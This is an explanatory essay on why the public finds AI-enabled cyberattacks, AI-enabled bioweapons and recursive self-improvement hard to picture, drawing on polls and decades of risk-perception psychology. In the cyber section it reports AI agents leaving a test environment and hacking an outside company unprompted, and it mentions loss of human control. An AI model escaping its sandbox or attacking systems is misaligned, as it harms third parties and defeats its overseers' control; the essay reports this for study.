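# How the public judges AI-enabled cyberattacks, AI-enabled biological weapons and self-improving AI, and why these risks are hard to picture

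## The three risks and what a person must imagine to judge them

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and many of the researchers who study it, single out three ways it could do harm on a very large scale. People could use AI to attack computer systems or to make biological weapons, and AI could take over the work of developing better AI, so that the technology advances faster than anyone can check it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the dangers that the maker of ChatGPT tests its models for, covers all three and groups chemical weapons with biological ones. Experts tend to rank these risks near the top of AI's dangers, though they disagree widely about how likely each is.

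The public has much less experience to draw on. Many people remember a computer failure that closed an airport or a bank, but there is no known epidemic that someone started with AI's help, and hardly anyone outside a few companies has watched AI speed up AI research. Even people who warn about these risks struggle to describe them. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic over safety, wrote that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios", according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk*.

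Part of the difficulty lies in how a developer chooses which risks to track. OpenAI sets the bar for "severe harm" at thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also requires that the harm be "net new", meaning that nobody could have brought it about in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost, with the tools of 2021. The company reserves its highest danger level for threats with "no ready precedent". A list drawn up on these terms will consist largely of things that nobody can recall. (OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports, so the thresholds may change.)

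The warnings could still be wrong. In the same Associated Press article, published in the Los Angeles Times, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on an OpenAI advisory council, says the doomsday arguments are science fiction and help the companies recruit. The lack of a precedent can't settle the matter, because there would be none yet even if a first attack were coming.

### Cyber misuse

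Cyber misuse means using AI to break into, disrupt or steal from computer systems. An attack starts with a flaw, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something its makers never intended. The attacker finds the flaw, uses it to get inside, and then, for example, copies files or locks them until someone pays. If the computers run a hospital's records or a power grid, the service can fail.

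*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that AI is already being used for several of these steps. In one competition, an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025, a developer reported that an attacker had used its models for 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. As of December 2025, when the review's evidence ends, nobody had reported a real attack that AI carried out from start to finish. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) have since left a test environment and hacked the company Hugging Face. This is a separate problem from misuse, because no person had told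 the agents to attack that company.

It is less clear how much AI adds to the danger. Defenders can use the same skill to find and fix flaws first, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether attackers or defenders gain more. They also could not say whether AI had made attacks more frequent, since better detection would raise the number of recorded attacks too.

Ordinary people have seen the last step in this chain, such as a broken card reader or a cancelled flight, though often no attacker was involved. They see almost nothing of the flaw or the intrusion, apart from an occasional request to install an update. So they can easily picture the harm, but they have to take AI's part in it on trust. The scale of the harm is harder to picture. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that a swarm of AI agents could within months take over the internet and cause billions of dollars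 in damage. The Los Angeles Times reports that some experts call this far-fetched because the internet is too divided for anything to seize all of it. Experience of ordinary outages doesn't help people much in judging who is right.

### Biological misuse

Biological misuse means using AI to help someone obtain, design or spread a dangerous toxin or pathogen (a virus or organism that causes disease). An attack with a pathogen goes from knowledge to laboratory work to release, and then the pathogen spreads from person to person. The research organisation RAND has outlined a scenario like this, summarised by the Los Angeles Times, in which people plan and carry out the attack.

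AI most directly affects what people know. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argued that the danger grows with the number of people who have the skill and access to make a new pathogen. They cited an estimate of 30,000 such people and expected AI assistants to multiply that number. The argument is weakest in assuming that people who know how to make a pathogen can make one. Bengio and colleagues report that it is still hard to tell how much material barriers hold people back, and that researchers disagree over whether AI mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient. OpenAI sets a separate threshold for each danger. A model meets the lower threshold if it can help a novice make a known threat, and the higher one if it can help an expert make a highly dangerous new threat.

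In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models could give novices real help. This is a weaker claim than "the models help novices", and it is hard to convey because some people will take it as an alarm and others will conclude that nothing has happened.

People know the last link, the spread of disease, from experience. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the omicron variant of COVID-19, which infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection. The first link is partly familiar too, since anyone who has asked a chatbot a medical question has seen AI provide biological knowledge. Most people have little experience of the steps in between, since few have been inside a laboratory that handles pathogens. For a deliberate release, Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of the cult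 Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but the cult used a chemical, which does not spread as an infection does.

To judge how likely the attack is, a person has to consider the middle steps that are hard to picture, because the attack succeeds only if every step does. If each of the four steps had an even chance of succeeding once the one before it had succeeded, for example, the attack would have a one in sixteen chance. Picturing only the pandemic leaves out the steps before it, and a person who can't picture the laboratory at all may put the chance at zero.

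### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do that research faster or better. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". A machine rewriting its own code is one version of this process. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a broader loop that can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. The process is recursive only if the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next, so AI helping with research is not enough to prove there is a loop.

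*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) notes that some writers apply the term "recursive self-improvement" to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, a definition that would cover nearly all technologies, while others apply it only to research that AI has fully automated. OpenAI's marker for its highest level is more concrete. It requires a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example four weeks, sustained for several months.

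Suppose each new generation of AI is an equal step forward and the first takes 12 months to build. If each generation halves the time needed for the next, they take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. However many generations follow, the total stays below 24 months, because each one takes half the time left before that mark. If each generation instead takes longer than the last, progress slows down. The table shows how many months have passed when each generation is finished.

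| Generation | Each takes 12 months | Each takes half as long as the last | Half as long, but never under 3 months | Each takes 1.5 times as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 24 | 18 | 18 | 30 |
| 3 | 36 | 21 | 21 | 57 |
| 4 | 48 | 22.5 | 24 | 97.5 |
| 5 | 60 | 23.3 | 27 | 158 |
| 6 | 72 | 23.6 | 30 | 249 |

The halving column resembles a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord (2026) describes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* with a first step of two years and a total of four. Taken literally, the model fits infinitely many generations into a finite time. Ord thinks this highly unlikely, because the time needed to go once around the loop will probably reach a minimum. Even if each generation is shorter than the last, the total time may not be finite. Generations of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3,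 4 and 5) keep shrinking, yet their total grows without limit as the series continues.

The column with a floor uses three months because Chan and colleagues report that training a leading model can take that long or longer. The floor removes the infinity, but after the third generation AI still advances four times as fast as in the steady case. So even someone who finds the explosion absurd has a large change to consider.

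Researchers disagree about which column is closest to the truth. Better AI means more and faster researchers, which shortens the next round of improvement. But the easy ideas run out first, experiments need computing power and data, some tasks may resist automation, and training takes time. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop sustains itself only if a one-point gain on an index of AI capability makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% since AI coding agents arrived, and that it is rising.

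Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, agree that the threshold lies ahead. For a later time when AI does all the research, they cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for a quantity whose break-even value is 1. If it stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives central estimates of 1.07 for returns from efficiency and 3.45 for returns from capability. These favour an explosion, but the ranges, 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, are wide enough that the loop could also fizzle out. It is consistent to hold that the loop is too weak today and may be strong enough later.

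The public sees one part of AI self-improvement, the better AI, each time a new chatbot comes out. The research itself happens inside companies. Anthropic has reported that AI's share of its approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, but people outside the company can know this change only as a figure. Faster research is even harder to picture because it is a rate rather than an event.

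Cyber misuse ends in a failed service and biological misuse in sick people, but self-improvement ends in faster AI progress, so a person has to imagine at least one more step before anyone gets hurt. Chan and colleagues suggest that this step could be humans losing control of AI, power becoming concentrated in a few hands, or cyber and biological threats arriving before the defences against them. They also expect faster progress to bring medical cures sooner.

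### What a poll can measure

Because some of these links give people little to picture, respondents rely heavily on the information in the question. Polls on AI risk measure several different things, but news reports often treat them as the same thing.

Awareness means having heard of a risk or followed the news about it. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of US adults said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Prompted concern is the share of people who say they are worried after the survey names the risk. In the same poll, 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. Neither figure measures whether respondents could describe the harm. Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),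 most Americans worried that AI would harm people on its own, and more worried that people would use it to harm others.

Asking people an open question is a stricter test, because they have to name the problem themselves. Gallup has asked Americans for about 90 years what the country's most important problem is, and Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek news report, says the question is valuable because people answer in their own words. When Gallup asked it in 107 countries in 2025, an average of 23% named the economy. About a third of Americans named politics and government, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

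Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems people consider important. Surveys can measure it with open questions or lists. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war led voters' priorities before the US elections of November 2026. AI ranked higher in a Chapman University survey of fears from the spring of 2026. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that AI harming the political process came third and AI hurting the economy seventh, both above cyberterrorism. People worried about politics and the economy long before AI, so this ranking is weak evidence of how salient the three risks are.

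Estimated probability is how likely a person thinks the event is. In a Politico poll of September 2026, 17% of Americans said that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). One respondent may use "significant" to mean one in twenty and another to mean one in two. Poll questions can also leave the event vague. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, but an "attack" could mean a stolen file or a national blackout.

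One person can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control* quotes Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, whose first concern about AI was jobs, including his own. He described self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night and said, "I can just see that happening." He also knew the idea of AI turning on people, but he used the film *Terminator* to describe it and said he didn't know where it was going to land. He was highly aware of the catastrophic risk, but it was less salient to him than his job, and he gave no estimate of its probability. In the poll behind the article, about 8 in 10 US adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. If Theusch gave that answer, the figure includes both him and people who are preoccupied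 with the risk.

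## 1973 to 2006: experiments on how examples and images shape judgements of danger

Ron Theusch, the Minnesota truck driver, could see driverless trucks on the interstate, but he needed a film to describe an AI that turns on people. Since the early 1970s, psychologists have tested whether a difference like this changes how likely or how dangerous something seems. Their experiments used letters of the alphabet, elections, invented diseases and lotteries. None of the experiments below was about AI, so applying each one to the three AI risks requires an inference.

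### Examples that come to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) described a shortcut they called the availability heuristic, in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. For example, a person may judge divorce to be common in their town if they can quickly think of several divorces among people they know. The shortcut usually works because common things tend to be easier to recall. It misleads when examples are easy to recall for another reason, such as fame.

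The paper describes ten studies with about 1,500 participants. The first tested whether people can sense how easily examples will come to mind. Students had seven seconds to guess how many words they could make from nine letters in two minutes. Across 16 puzzles, the guesses rose and fell almost exactly with the number of words the students made (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match). So people have a good sense of this ease before they have produced many examples.

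The best-known study used the letters K, L, N, R and V, which all appear more often as the third letter of an English word than as the first. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K as the third letter. Of 152 participants, 105 judged most of the five letters to be more common at the start. In other versions of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

Tversky and Kahneman chose those letters because the shortcut fails on them. In the word count they used, only eight consonants were more common in third place than in first, so the same intuition would have been right for most consonants. The study therefore shows that the shortcut can mislead people, but not how often. Peter Sedlmeier, Ralph Hertwig and a colleague later tested a broader set of letters and found that people's estimates roughly followed the true proportions, but varied less from letter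 to letter.

Another of the ten studies is less open to this objection, because Tversky and Kahneman made the lists themselves. They played people a list of 39 names, such as one with 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men. One group wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the more famous names and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether the list had more men or more women, and 80 of them chose the sex with the more famous names, although that sex had fewer names on the list.

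All of these questions have a right answer that could be found by counting. A first epidemic started with AI's help would have no earlier cases to count. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge such events by trying to build a story that leads from the present to the event. If they can't think of a reasonable one, they judge the event impossible or very unlikely, and if one compelling story comes to mind, the event seems probable. This part of the paper bears most directly on AI risks, but it has no experiment behind it. Tversky and Kahneman called it speculation and illustrated it with everyday cases, such as a driver who expects an accident after passing an overturned car.

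They cited one piece of field research, a 1962 study in which the geographer Robert Kates found that people who managed land on flood plains treated recent floods as the worst they had to worry about. Those floods made them take the danger seriously but also kept them from preparing for a larger one. Similarly, a person who has lived through a day without card payments may take that day as the worst a cyberattack could do.

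In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, how often people die from various causes. According to *Availability*, a Read the Sequences essay on errors of judgement, participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, although disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was twice as common.

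A natural explanation is that people hear more about murders than suicides, but the study did not vary what people heard, so it can't show whether this is the cause. Some of the error could also arise because people who don't know a figure tend to guess somewhere in the middle. That could shrink the gap between their estimates of deaths from accidents and from disease, but it would not lead them to rank homicide above suicide.

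### Imagining an event, and failing to imagine it

If ease of recall affects judgement, imagining an event that has never happened might affect it too. Carroll (1978) tested this in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*. Before the 1976 US presidential election, he asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. The students who imagined Carter winning gave him a better chance of victory than those who imagined Ford winning did.

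In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's win-loss record did not change. Asking students to explain the imagined result as well had no further effect, so Carroll concluded that the mental image had caused the difference in predictions.

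The effect was therefore patchy even in the original paper. Carroll also compared people who had imagined one outcome with people who had imagined its opposite, so the comparison can't show how much either group's expectations changed. And a Carter victory was easy to picture because people had seen candidates win elections before.

In 1985 Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues tested what happens when people struggle to imagine a danger. Their experiment is the closest laboratory match to the problem of explaining an AI risk. Students at Arizona State University read that a disease called Hyposcenia-B was becoming more common on campus. Some read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as low energy, muscle aches and frequent severe headaches. Others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an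 inflamed liver. The disease did not exist, so none of the students had any memory of it.

Some students in each group only read the description. The rest also imagined having the disease for three weeks and wrote down in detail how they would feel. Everyone then rated how likely they were to catch it. Compared with only reading the description, imagining the aches and headaches made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while imagining the disorientation and inflamed liver made them think it was less likely.

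The students who only read the descriptions gave similar ratings to both versions, so the result can't be explained just by an inflamed liver sounding rarer than a headache. The ratings differed when students tried to picture the illness. Those with the harder task seem to have noticed that they were struggling and taken this as a sign that it wouldn't happen.

Most people can imagine finding their bank account empty. Imagining AI systems that speed up AI research is harder, more like imagining an inflamed liver. If the result carries over to AI, a speaker who urges an audience to picture recursive self-improvement could persuade them less than one who just states the claim. That would count against the common advice to make every risk vivid, at least when the speaker can't supply the picture.

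There are good reasons to doubt that this result carries over completely to AI risks. The students rated their own chance of falling ill, whereas an AI catastrophe would happen to a whole society. They gave their ratings straight after the exercise, and the experiment compared only two lists of symptoms. Later researchers repeated it with other undergraduates and told some of them that the symptoms belonged to AIDS. They found the same pattern for the invented disease, but for AIDS, the ease of picturing the symptoms made no significant difference. Imagining the AIDS symptoms did affect men and women differently. Men felt more vulnerable after imagining the symptoms than after reading about them, while women already felt more vulnerable after reading. Ease of imagining may therefore matter most for hazards people know almost nothing about. If so, it would matter more for self-improving AI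 than for a pandemic.

Other experiments support the idea that people treat difficulty as information. In one from 1991, described in Kitzmann and Mistele's *The Availability Heuristic*, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people to recall either six or 12 occasions when they had been assertive. Those who recalled 12 had more evidence of their assertiveness but rated themselves less assertive, because finding 12 examples had been hard. Asking people to come up with 12 ways AI could cause a disaster might backfire in the same way. It is less clear what happens when someone else supplies the list.

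People can also discount how easy or hard it feels to recall examples. Wänke and colleagues (1995), in *The availability heuristic revisited*, led students to believe that an irrelevant feature of the situation was helping or hindering their recall. Students gave the lowest estimates of frequency when they thought it was helping and the highest when they thought it was hindering. So a speaker who explains why a risk is hard to picture might stop listeners from treating that difficulty as evidence against the risk. The experiment had only 28 students, so it is weak support for this advice.

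Attempts to turn such findings into better health messages have had mixed results. *Ease of Imagination, Message Framing and Physical Activity Messages* reports a failed attempt to repeat an earlier study, which had found that a message about the harms of not exercising worked better when people could easily imagine the symptoms of heart disease. Among 171 students and older adults, it made no difference whether the message stressed the harms of not exercising or the benefits of exercising. Ease of imagining did matter for some people. Those who exercised least and had to imagine symptoms that were harder to picture had the worst attitudes to exercise afterwards.

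In the preparatory work for that study, students found an irregular heartbeat hard to imagine, but people over 55 found it easy, perhaps because more of them had felt one or knew someone who had. How easy an event is to picture therefore depends on the person. A hospital manager who has worked through a computer failure and an engineer who has trained an AI model will each find a different AI risk easy to imagine.

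In 1993, Frey and Eagly found that a vivid audio message persuaded people less than a plain one when they were free to attend to whatever they liked. One explanation is that the images distracted listeners by setting off thoughts that had little to do with the argument.

Imagery still seems to matter in some settings even when people are given a statistic. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* (2004) describes two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder suspect who claimed that his DNA matched the evidence by coincidence. Jurors gave this claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

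### Dread, the unknown and accidents as signals

How risky a danger feels depends on more than how likely it seems. For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and their co-authors asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Besides overall risk and benefit, participants rated nine qualities of each hazard on seven-point scales, including whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether scientists understand it, how new it is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, and whether people dread it.

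Many of the nine ratings moved together. A hazard that people rated as new, for example, they tended also to rate as poorly understood. Factor analysis is a method that looks for a few underlying scores that could produce such a pattern. With two scores, the rating of a hazard on any one scale is roughly

rating ≈ a × (first score) + b × (second score),

where a and b belong to the scale and the two scores belong to the hazard. If the formula comes close to the real ratings, two numbers per hazard can stand in for nine. The method finds the scores, but the researchers have to name them by looking at which scales have a large a or b.

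*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) drew on larger studies and named the two dimensions dread risk and unknown risk. A hazard scores high on dread if people feel it is uncontrollable, catastrophic, deadly and unfairly distributed. It scores high on unknown risk if it seems new, hard to observe, slow to show its effects and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored near the top on both. Members of the League ranked it as the riskiest of the 30 hazards, and a group of risk experts ranked it 20th. The experts' rankings followed deaths per year fairly closely, while the public's followed dread.

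Slovic treated the public's view as more than a mistake, since a person who cares about catastrophe, consent and fairness has reasons to fear a hazard that has killed few people so far. But his method uses average ratings, so it describes how hazards differ more than how people differ. Two people can disagree sharply about a hazard even when its average rating is stable. The ratings also can't prove that dread makes a hazard seem risky, since people may dread it because they already think it risky.

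The dimensions help to explain why some small accidents have large effects. Slovic argued that a train crash that kills many people may cause little disturbance beyond the victims' families, because people think they understand trains. A minor nuclear reactor accident can cause far more disturbance, because people take it as a signal that worse may follow. His example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but led to stricter regulation and helped to turn the public against nuclear power.

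A strong reaction to such a signal can be reasonable. Suppose a person thinks a new kind of plant has a 90% chance of being very safe, with one serious accident in 10,000 years, and a 10% chance of being much less safe, with one in 100 years. If an accident happens in the plant's first year, the person should then be about 92% confident that the plant is the less safe kind, because an accident that soon is 100 times as likely with that kind. A train crash would barely change anyone's estimate of how safe trains are, because there are long records of train crashes.

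Nobody rated the three AI risks in these studies, so their places on the two dimensions are inferred from the definitions. Biological misuse probably scores very high on dread, since an epidemic could kill large numbers of people who never agreed to the risk. It may score lower on unknown risk because disease is old and doctors understand much of it, even though pathogens are invisible and AI's part in it is new. Cyber misuse is harder to place because it ranges from theft from a bank account, which is common and rarely fatal, to an attack on a power grid, which could score high on dread. People can't observe the intrusion itself in either case.

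Recursive self-improvement probably scores highest of the three on unknown risk, since it is new, happens out of public view and divides experts. Its dread score could vary widely, because people who connect faster research with losing control of AI have more reason to dread it than people who think of better chatbots. If Slovic's account is right, even a small incident involving self-improving AI could have a large signal value, provided people recognised that self-improving AI was involved.

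### Growth that outruns a straight line

People can underestimate something that keeps multiplying if they judge it by its small beginning. In another of their ten studies, Tversky and Kahneman gave people five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and their median estimate was 512. Another group, whose median estimate was 2,250, saw the same numbers in descending order. The answer is 40,320, about 18 times the higher estimate. People seem to have multiplied the first few numbers and raised the result to allow for the rest, which gave a lower figure when the first numbers were small.

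In 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria tested how well people predict exponential growth, in which a quantity is multiplied by the same factor in each period. Participants saw the first few values of a series, as figures or as a graph, and estimated a later one. Often two-thirds of them gave an answer below 10% of the correct value. The errors were larger when the growth was faster. Explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help, and people who dealt with growth in their daily work did no better. This tendency to underestimate is now called exponential growth bias.

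Suppose a malicious program infects 1 computer and the number of infected computers doubles every month. After three months there are 8. The number rose by 4 in the last month, so a person who assumes it grows in a straight line adds 4 for each further month.

| Month | Straight-line guess | True figure if doubling continues |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 20 | 64 |
| 9 | 32 | 512 |
| 12 | 44 | 4,096 |

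After six months, when someone might first check the guess, it is too low by a factor of about three, which is easy to put down to bad luck. After a year, it is too low by a factor of about 93.

Self-improving AI could make the error worse, because each step might take less time than the last. In the earlier example, the first generation of AI took 12 months and the second took six. A person who assumes the third will also take six months will expect it 24 months after the start. If the time keeps halving, more than six generations will have arrived by then. If each generation takes at least three months, four will have arrived.

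These figures depend on the growth continuing. Wagenaar and Sagaria could mark answers as wrong because they had written the formula, but nobody has a formula for AI progress. Real growth slows when there are few computers left to infect or, in the case of AI, perhaps when computing power or easy ideas run short. A person who draws a straight line may therefore be closer to the truth than one who draws a curve. Still, the experiments suggest that a fast outcome seeming absurd is only weak evidence against it.

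### Rare events, lived through or described

People can learn about a risk by living with it or by reading about it. In 2004 Ralph Hertwig, Greg Barron, Elke Weber and Ido Erev showed that these two ways of learning can lead to opposite choices. One group of students read the exact odds of several pairs of lotteries. Another group saw only two buttons on a screen, and each press showed one result drawn from the lottery behind that button. These students could press the buttons as often as they liked before choosing a lottery to play for real.

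In one problem, students chose between a certain loss of 3 and a 10% chance of losing 32. The gamble attracted 36% of those who read the odds and 72% of those who learned them by pressing buttons. The researchers concluded that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience.

Small samples explain part of the gap. Students typically tried each button about seven times, and someone who tries a button with a 10% chance of a loss seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that small samples explain most of the gap, because people sensibly weighed the outcomes they saw but saw too few. Later studies found that the gap shrinks, but doesn't always disappear, when people see representative samples.

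The problem of small samples is worse for a danger that affects a whole society. Each car accident gives somebody experience, and other people hear about it. But if a worldwide catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 74% chance that 30 years will pass without one. Everybody then shares the same uneventful 30 years, so asking more people doesn't help anyone judge the risk.

In 2006, Elke Weber applied this reasoning to climate change to explain why global warming did not yet frighten people. She argued that most people's experience of the weather gave them little cause for alarm, and that scientists' statistics did not produce the fear that leads people to act. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues had earlier separated the emotions a person feels while thinking about a risk, such as fear, from the emotions the person expects to feel if it happens. Someone can predict that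 a flood would be terrible but feel little while saying so. Weber's 2006 argument drew on existing research, and she did not test whether a more frightening message would have changed what people did.

Her argument doesn't necessarily conflict with the lottery result that people overweight rare events they read about. The students who read about a lottery got an exact probability from someone who knew it. Scientists' warnings about AI are also descriptions, but they usually come with no number, or with several numbers from experts who disagree. People who hear them have neither a trustworthy description nor any experience of the event, so the lottery studies can't predict whether they will overestimate or underestimate the risk.

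### Stories with many steps

A detailed story can make an unfamiliar danger easier to picture, but the added detail can also make the story seem more likely when it is actually less likely. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described a woman named Linda to students. She was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, had studied philosophy and cared about social justice. About 85% of the students thought Linda was more likely to be a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller.

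Someone can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Judging otherwise is called the conjunction fallacy. The description fits a feminist so well that people think of the wrong answer before they work through the logic. Kahneman (2002), in *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, defined intuitions as thoughts and preferences that "come to mind quickly and without much reflection".

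The same paper included a test that more closely resembles warnings about AI. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters about events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The average estimate was 0.14% for a break in relations and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a break, although an invasion is only one of the ways a break could happen. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made it easier to believe.

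Critics have long argued that the Linda problem exaggerates the error, because some readers may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, and others may take "probable" to mean "plausible". Tversky and Kahneman found that the share of people who made the error on a question about heart attacks fell from 65% to 25% when the question asked how many people out of 100 fitted each description. The objection about "bank teller" does not explain the forecasters' answers, because each forecaster saw only one of the two events and had nothing to contrast it with.

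The biological attack described earlier had four steps, which were knowledge, laboratory work, release and spread. If each step has an even chance of success, the attack has a one in 16 chance of succeeding. Adding a first step, in which someone decides to try it, halves that to one in 32, or about 3%. A storyteller who describes all five steps well may still leave the audience thinking that the attack is more likely than not. The result depends heavily on the chance at each step, and at 90% per step the five-step attack would have a 59% chance of success.

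An outcome can be likely even if a particular story about how it happens is unlikely, because there may be other ways to reach it. If there were ten separate routes to the same disaster, each with a 3% chance and none affecting the others, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 26%. People also judge such combined chances badly. In an experiment described in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), most people preferred a bet that required seven successes in a row, each with a 90% chance, to a simple bet with a 50% chance. Most also preferred the simple bet to one that required at least one success in seven tries, each with a 10% chance. The first bet had a 48% chance of winning and the last had a 52% chance, so most people chose the worse bet both times.

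If people judge cyberattacks as they judged these bets, they will tend to overrate a company's chance of stopping every attack on its computers and underrate the attackers' chance of succeeding at least once in many tries. They will also tend to overrate the chance of any one plot that needs many steps to succeed.

A speaker might respond by listing every route to the disaster. Logically, an additional route cannot make the disaster less likely. But Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found across 13 experiments that telling people about more causes of an outcome can make it seem less likely, although some earlier research had pointed the other way. People who are too easily convinced by a long, detailed story may therefore still underestimate the danger when given a long list of possible causes.

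## 1983 to 2021: what a film, real attacks and a pandemic did to public judgement

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of an image or an example, but they measure it within minutes, and usually for a danger that doesn't affect the participants' own lives. Events outside the laboratory provide a less controlled test. Between 1983 and 2021, researchers and pollsters asked people about related dangers around the time of a television film, a series of letters containing anthrax, a pandemic and several large cyberattacks. If people need a precedent before they take a risk seriously, their answers should have changed once they had one.

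### A television film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors around Lawrence, Kansas, fall ill and run out of food. About 100 million people watched it, according to *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* (Powell, 2023), a thesis on the media and polls of the time. Atomic bombs had hit two cities in 1945, but nobody had lived through a war fought with thousands of nuclear weapons, and the film gave people a picture of one.

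In *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed the same households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards, and called its impact "substantial". After the broadcast, people thought about nuclear war more and had changed their estimates of how likely it was. They thought they had less chance of surviving one and were less keen to survive. They also felt less able to help prevent a war, yet more of them said they intended to do something about it, especially those who had watched the film.

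Adams (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, found almost no change in opinion. His team telephoned 510 people nationwide on the evening of the broadcast, before the film began, and 418 after it ended. The two groups gave the same level of support to a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons and held the same views on how likely and how severe a nuclear war would be. The one clear shift favoured President Ronald Reagan. The share of people who refused to say whether Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% to 58%. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, the published account of the same survey, attributed this shift to people rallying round the flag.

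The timing of the surveys probably explains part of the disagreement. Politicians and campaigners had argued about the film for weeks, so many people were already thinking about nuclear war by the evening it aired. Schofield and Pavelchak took their first measurement earlier in the build-up, while Adams took his at its height and so could detect only what the film itself added. With samples of that size, he would probably have missed a shift of less than about six points. Schofield and Pavelchak also found many of the changes across their whole sample, including people who had not watched, so some of the effect must have come from the controversy.

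Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the many studies of the film. They consistently found that it made nuclear war more salient, but that this effect faded after several weeks. People also became more pessimistic about food, shelter and medical care after an attack. The studies repeatedly found no change in the policies people favoured, which Fiske explained by arguing that attention strengthens whatever reaction a person already has. She also concluded that the film had essentially no effect on how likely people thought a war was or how much they felt they could do about it. Schofield and Pavelchak's later paper contradicts her on both points.

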